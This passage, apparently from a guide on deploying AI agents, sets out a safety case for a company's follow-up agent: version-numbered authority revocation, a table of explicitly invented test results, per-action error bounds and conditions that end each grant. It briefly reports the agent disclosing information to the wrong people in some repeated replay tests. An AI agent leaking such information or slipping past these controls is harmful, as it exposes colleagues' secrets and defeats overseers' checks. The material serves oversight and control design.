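AWS recommends running the full set of tests after every change to the code or configuration, and blocking the release if any fail. A company that rents its agent needs the vendor to announce changes in advance, or it won't know when to rerun the tests.

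Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets and should lose some of its authority when markets become turbulent. Similarly, when a company is about to announce redundancies, its documents contain more secrets, and a disclosure would do more damage than during the canary.

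Revoking the agent's authority also has to stop messages that are waiting to go out. Shajari's system assigns a new version number whenever the agent's authority changes and, just before an action runs, rejects it if it was approved under an older version. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, but a delay in sending messages creates the same problem. If the company suspends reminders at 10:00, a reminder queued at 9:55 with a ten-minute delay must not go out at 10:05.

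### A file of evidence for the follow-up agent

Engineers use the term *safety case* for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company's safety case for its follow-up agent could start with a table like this one, in which all the results are invented:

| Method | Result | Use in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated workplace and colleagues | The agent had no rule for people on leave, so developers added one | Finding faults, but not estimating rates, because simulators misjudge people |
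| Replay | No disclosures in 3,000 prefixes, but 3 of 50 risky threads led to one when testers tried each thread 200 times | Most answers still need approval |
| Shadow mode with a dry run | The agent mixed up two people with the same name until developers fixed it, and recipients said they would have wanted 90% of the reminders | The live data works, and reminders are seldom a nuisance |
| Approved drafts | Reminders raised same-day approvals from 30% to 50%, and reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted bad drafts | Reminders work, and reviewers provide limited protection |
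| Canary rollout | No harmful messages among 4,000 in 20 teams over 40 working days | Upper limits for each class |

The file should also identify which evidence comes from this agent in this company and which comes from elsewhere. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, makes this distinction so that readers don't assume a borrowed principle has been tested. For example, Google's experience with Team Agent is a good reason to look for a bystander effect, but it doesn't show how often one would occur in this company.

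During the canary, the agent sent reminders, tentative meeting invitations and links to the staff handbook without approval. Its other answers and all documents still needed approval, and graders judged those drafts as the agent had written them. The company assumes a correlation of 0.05 within teams and 2 minutes saved per message. U × C is then the largest average harm per message that is plausible given the record.

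| Action | Messages | Effective sample size | Upper limit (U) | Average cost of harm (C) | U × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reminders | 1,600 | 323 | 0.9% | 2 hours | 1.1 minutes | Live |
| Tentative meetings | 600 | 245 | 1.2% | 1 hour | 0.7 minutes | Live |
| Links to the handbook | 800 | 271 | 1.1% | 1 hour | 0.7 minutes | Live |
| Other answers | 800 | 271 | 1.1% | 50 hours | 33 minutes | Approval |
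| Documents | 200 | 138 | 2.2% | 100 hours | 130 minutes | Permanent approval |

Reminders would still pass if graders had noticed only 60% of harmful messages, but not if each harmful message wasted an average of 4 hours instead of 2. The company should therefore limit the time lost, so it lets the agent remind people only about threads they can already read, holds each reminder for ten minutes while a separate program checks the recipient, and allows at most two reminders per person a week.

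Waiting for more data won't justify live authority for the other answers. Because a mistake in one of them wastes 50 hours, the upper limit on their error rate would have to be 1 in 1,500. That requires an effective sample size of 4,500, and all 40 teams together can supply at most 800. The company could instead separate out another narrow group of answers whose mistakes waste less time, as it did with links to the handbook, and test that group on its own.

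The last part of the file sets out what would end each grant:

- If the agent discloses anything to the wrong person, the company suspends that action class in every team on the same day and cancels any queued messages.
- If the model, instructions or tools change, the affected classes return to approved drafts. Reminders need an effective sample size of only 180 to qualify again, which 40 teams could supply with about 220 drafts in three working days.
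- If people in teams with the agent answer each other's questions noticeably less than before, the company suspends its answers there and asks the teams why.
- If the company starts planning redundancies or a merger, a named manager reviews every grant before the planning documents go into shared folders.
- If nobody renews a grant within six months, it expires.
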